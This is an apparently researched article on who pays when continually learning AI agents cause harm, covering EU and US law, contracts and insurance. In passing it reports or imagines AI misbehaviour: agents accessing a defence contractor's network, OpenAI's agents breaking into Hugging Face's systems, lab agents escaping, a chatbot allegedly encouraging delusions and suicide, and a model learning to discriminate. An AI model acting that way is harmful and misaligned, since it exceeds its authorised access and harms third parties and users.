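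Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how these rules apply to a device's own adaptations. The AI Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, treats monitoring after release as key to addressing risks from systems that keep learning.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in summer 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education and credit assessment among the stand-alone systems, which also include AI used to price life and health insurance. An agent that only processes invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

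Once the duties apply, they could strengthen claims under the Directive, because a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. But Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still exempts research, testing and development before a system is released. A laboratory's experimental agents may therefore fall outside the Act, even if they escape and damage someone else's computers.

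### A model that learns to discriminate

Liability becomes harder to assign when several parties have shaped the agent. In an example from Wilf-Townsend (2025), *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model, and a software firm then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance salesperson uses the tool for some time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients.

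The salesperson who caused the change may not know how to detect it, and the developer, who understands such risks best, no longer controls what the model learns. Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning weakens the usual case for holding AI laboratories responsible by separating knowledge from control in this way.

In Europe, the clients would probably get nothing under the Directive. Discrimination is not on its list of losses, and its preamble states that discrimination alone does not create a claim. The clients would have to use equality laws, mainly against the salesperson or the insurer that refused them or charged them more. Whoever paid could then try to recover the money from the software firm under their contract with it.

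The result would be different if the tool had injured someone. Suppose the same developer's model was inside the boiler agent, a software firm sold the agent under its own name, and an installer's corrections taught it to ignore the warning. The software firm would be liable without proof of carelessness. The developer would share that liability only if its model was itself defective. The installer would probably not count as a manufacturer, though a court might find them careless under ordinary national law.

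An American court would first ask whether the tool is a product or a service. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that harm from a service usually leads to a negligence claim, in which the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. The salesperson could be liable for "negligent supervision" after failing to check the tool's decisions. The software firm could be negligent if it never tested how the tool changed in customers' hands. The developer's precautions worked when it released the model, so it has the best defence unless it should have foreseen that ordinary use would undo them.

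Strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, would help these clients less. American courts usually reserve it for injuries and damaged property, whereas these clients lost money by paying too much for insurance. Plaintiffs with physical injuries often have to show that a safer design was available. Continual learning may make this easier, because they can point to the same agent with learning switched off. The company would then have to argue that that version would have done more harm overall.

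Gabison and Xian also describe the least-cost avoider principle, which places liability on the party that could have prevented the accident most cheaply. Suppose the salesperson would have to pay a consultant $3,000 to test the tool for bias, while the software firm could run the same test automatically for all its customers at $20 each. Under this principle, the software firm should bear the loss. That changes if the salesperson runs the tool on a private computer and the firm cannot see what the tool has learned.

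A court could find out when the bias arose, but only if someone kept checkpoints of the developer's original, the software firm's adapted version and the version the salesperson was using. It could give each checkpoint the same 1,000 applications twice, the second time changing only details that suggest the applicant's race. If only the salesperson's version treated the two sets differently, the tool had learned to discriminate while in use.

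Agents that work in groups make the evidence harder to trace. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household whose agent calls on many others to improve the household's internet connection. Months later, investigators find that one of them used a defence contractor's network, but some of the agents no longer exist and no company accepts that the agent responsible was its own. Arbel and colleagues propose that the law require agents to act through a new kind of company, owned by identifiable people, with a digital certificate for each action. That would identify an owner, but not the user whose work had taught the agent to act as it did.

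### American suits and bills

No American court appears to have decided after a trial who pays for damage done by an autonomous agent. The nearest ruling concerns software that screens job applicants. Li reports in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that in July 2024 a federal court in California let a discrimination case against the software company Workday proceed, holding that both Workday and the employers that used its software could be directly liable. The case became a nationwide collective action in May 2025. The court has not found that Workday discriminated, but its reasoning would help victims in Wilf-Townsend's example who wanted to sue the software firm as well as the salesperson.

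The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios in August that courts were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they saw AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing or monitoring its system, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. That is difficult while nobody has settled what reasonable care means, and more difficult if the system changed between the test and the accident. Another law professor, Anat Lior, noted that courts do not always need to understand how a system works internally. A self-driving car running a red light may be enough to establish fault.

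The largest cases so far concern chatbots. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It responds that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. If the cases reach trial, they could show how courts treat a company that trains a model partly on its users' approval.

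This summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. More than a dozen state attorneys general have since asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, and a court case may follow.

Congress is considering a more direct rule. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Because the developer in Wilf-Townsend's example did not intend the discrimination, the rule could shift much of the risk to the developer. Congress would still have to decide whether an action counts as the developer's if the model learned it from a customer's use. The draft is far from becoming law, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

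### How contracts move losses to customers

Most disputes between a supplier and a business customer will depend on their contract. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) finds that standard software terms leave the customer with nearly all the risk. Suppliers sell their software "as is", so they don't promise that an agent will act correctly. They may agree to cover third parties' copyright claims, but they seldom cover claims over an agent's actions. They usually exclude lost profits and lost data, and cap their liability at the fees the customer has paid.

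Suppose the building company pays $12,000 a year for its invoice agent, and the agent learns a bad rule that costs the company $500,000. Even if the company proves the supplier was at fault, it can recover at most $12,000, or 2.4% of the loss. The supplier decides how the agent learns but has little financial reason to prevent such a loss, apart from protecting its reputation and keeping the customer.

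Contracts also often leave out the customer's right to suspend the agent, see its logs or get help with an investigation. Clifford Chance recommends negotiating for these rights and for higher limits on liability. A bank that spends millions may succeed, but the building company will probably have to accept the standard terms. It can still protect itself by limiting what the agent may do, for example by requiring a clerk's approval for large payments.

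Under the Directive, a contract cannot limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person, but companies can generally agree how to split the cost among themselves. Advisers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* are therefore telling companies to review their warranties, indemnities and limits on liability. For a learning agent, the most useful new contract term might specify who pays for harm caused by what the customer taught it.

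### Firms too small to pay

Liability deters a firm only up to the value of what it could lose. Lawyers call a defendant with too little money to pay damages "judgment-proof". Wilf-Townsend notes that liability could do less to deter users from changing a model's behaviour if they are judgment-proof.

The table extends the opening example by supposing that the harm falls on other people and that each firm can lose no more than its assets. It shows the highest chance of a $500,000 loss that each firm would accept for a gain of $9,000 a year.

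| Firm's assets | Share of the loss it could pay | Highest chance of harm it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 or more | 100% | 1.8% |
| $100,000 | 20% | 9% |
| $50,000 | 10% | 18% |
| $10,000 | 2% | 90% |

Owners who want their firm to survive will be more careful than this. But a new company with few assets and a chance of rapid growth may take a risk that an established one would refuse. The new company may also be the one that adapts a large developer's model for a particular industry, as in Wilf-Townsend's example.

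The law can reduce this problem by making a richer company share the liability, as the Directive does when a component is defective. It can also require firms to buy insurance, which provides money for compensation and gives the insurer a reason to check the agent. The companies that Arbel and colleagues propose would need such a rule, since an owner could otherwise give one very little money and let it fail after an accident.

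### Exclusions and specialist policies

Insurers are unsure about covering these risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion could apply to almost any use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI. A firm that adopts an agent may therefore have less cover than it expects.

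Even without an exclusion, a firm may not be covered for an accident if it has the wrong type of policy. Li gives the example of an agent that misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person. That would fall under errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. If an agent leaks passwords, the claim falls under cyber insurance instead.

Some insurers sell cover made for AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018, with policies that pay if a system does not perform as promised. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian startup, began selling cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Its chief executive told the Financial Times that a policy could pay if, for example, a chatbot was right 95% of the time when Armilla assessed it and later fell to 85%. Insurers usually set the price and limit of such policies for each customer, so few prices or limits are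 public.

This kind of cover suits a system that stays the same while its environment changes, but a learning agent also changes, and the customer influences how. If the invoice agent gets worse because clerks gave it careless corrections, the insurer may argue that the customer caused the loss. The insurer could also require a new assessment after every major update, which would add to the testing costs.

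### Why a changing agent is hard to price

Insurers set prices by estimating how often claims will occur and how large they will be. Li points out that agents leave a thin audit trail and do not always act the same way in the same situation, so it is hard to learn much even from a known accident. Continual learning also makes estimates harder because past claims come from versions of the agent no longer in use.

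Suppose 1,000 firms use the same invoice agent, and each has a 1% chance of a large loss in a year. The insurer expects about ten claims, enough for a rough estimate of the risk. If the agent changes every month, each version produces less than one claim on average. The chance of a month without claims would be 43% if the annual risk were still 1% and 19% if it had doubled, so the insurer could not tell from one such month whether the new version was safe.

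Shared weights also mean that one bad update can cause losses at every insured firm at once. If an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $500,000 loss, and the losses are unrelated, it expects to pay $5 million a year and will pay no more than $10 million in over 99% of years. If the losses all happen together, the average is still $5 million, but the insurer pays $500 million in one year out of a hundred. Company-specific weights would make a loss that large less likely, but the insurer would then have even less experience with each version.

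The extra premium an insurer charges for this uncertainty can determine whether a firm uses learning. If the insurer is confident that the risk is 1% and adds 40% for its costs and profit, the building company pays $7,000 and keeps $2,000 of its $9,000 gain. If the insurer cannot rule out a 3% risk and charges for it, the premium is $21,000, and the company is better off turning learning off, even if the true risk is only 1%.

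Insurers could reduce their uncertainty by offering lower premiums to firms that keep old checkpoints, limit the agent's spending and release updates to a few customers first. Without such discounts, insurance could weaken the deterrent effect of liability, since a fully insured firm has less reason to watch its agent.

### Does liability reward care or block useful systems?

The European Parliament debated AI liability on 22 October. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want to revive the separate AI liability rules that the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew last year. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and wants a new law to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that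 the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

Kokalari's reply leaves a gap, because the AI Act mainly sets duties and fines and does not provide compensation for victims. Victims can claim compensation under the Directive, but only for some losses. As a company, Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of the break-in. Even Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

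The economic objection to liability is stronger. A supplier that pays for all the harm its agent does, but collects only part of the benefit, may withhold an agent that would do more good than harm. Suppose learning creates $20,000 of value, of which the supplier collects $8,000 and users keep the rest, and the expected harm is $10,000. With full liability, the supplier would expect to lose $2,000 by releasing the agent, so it would withhold it, even though releasing it would bring society a net gain of $10,000. With no liability, the supplier would release this agent, but also one with an expected harm of $30,000.

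The supplier could often solve the first problem by raising its price, since users who gain $12,000 should be willing to pay another $2,000. Full liability therefore blocks useful agents mainly when the benefits go to people the supplier cannot charge, or when buyers cannot afford the higher price. Unlike an invoice agent, a free health assistant for people without a doctor might be such a case.

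A negligence rule is a compromise, because a supplier that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. It would let the useful agent in this example reach the market, and a court could hold the supplier of the more harmful one liable for releasing it. But the court has to know what reasonable care is, and there is no agreement yet on how often to test learning agents, what to record or when to switch learning off. Until there is, strict liability is easier to apply to injuries, while negligence is better suited to uses that benefit many people who don't pay for them.
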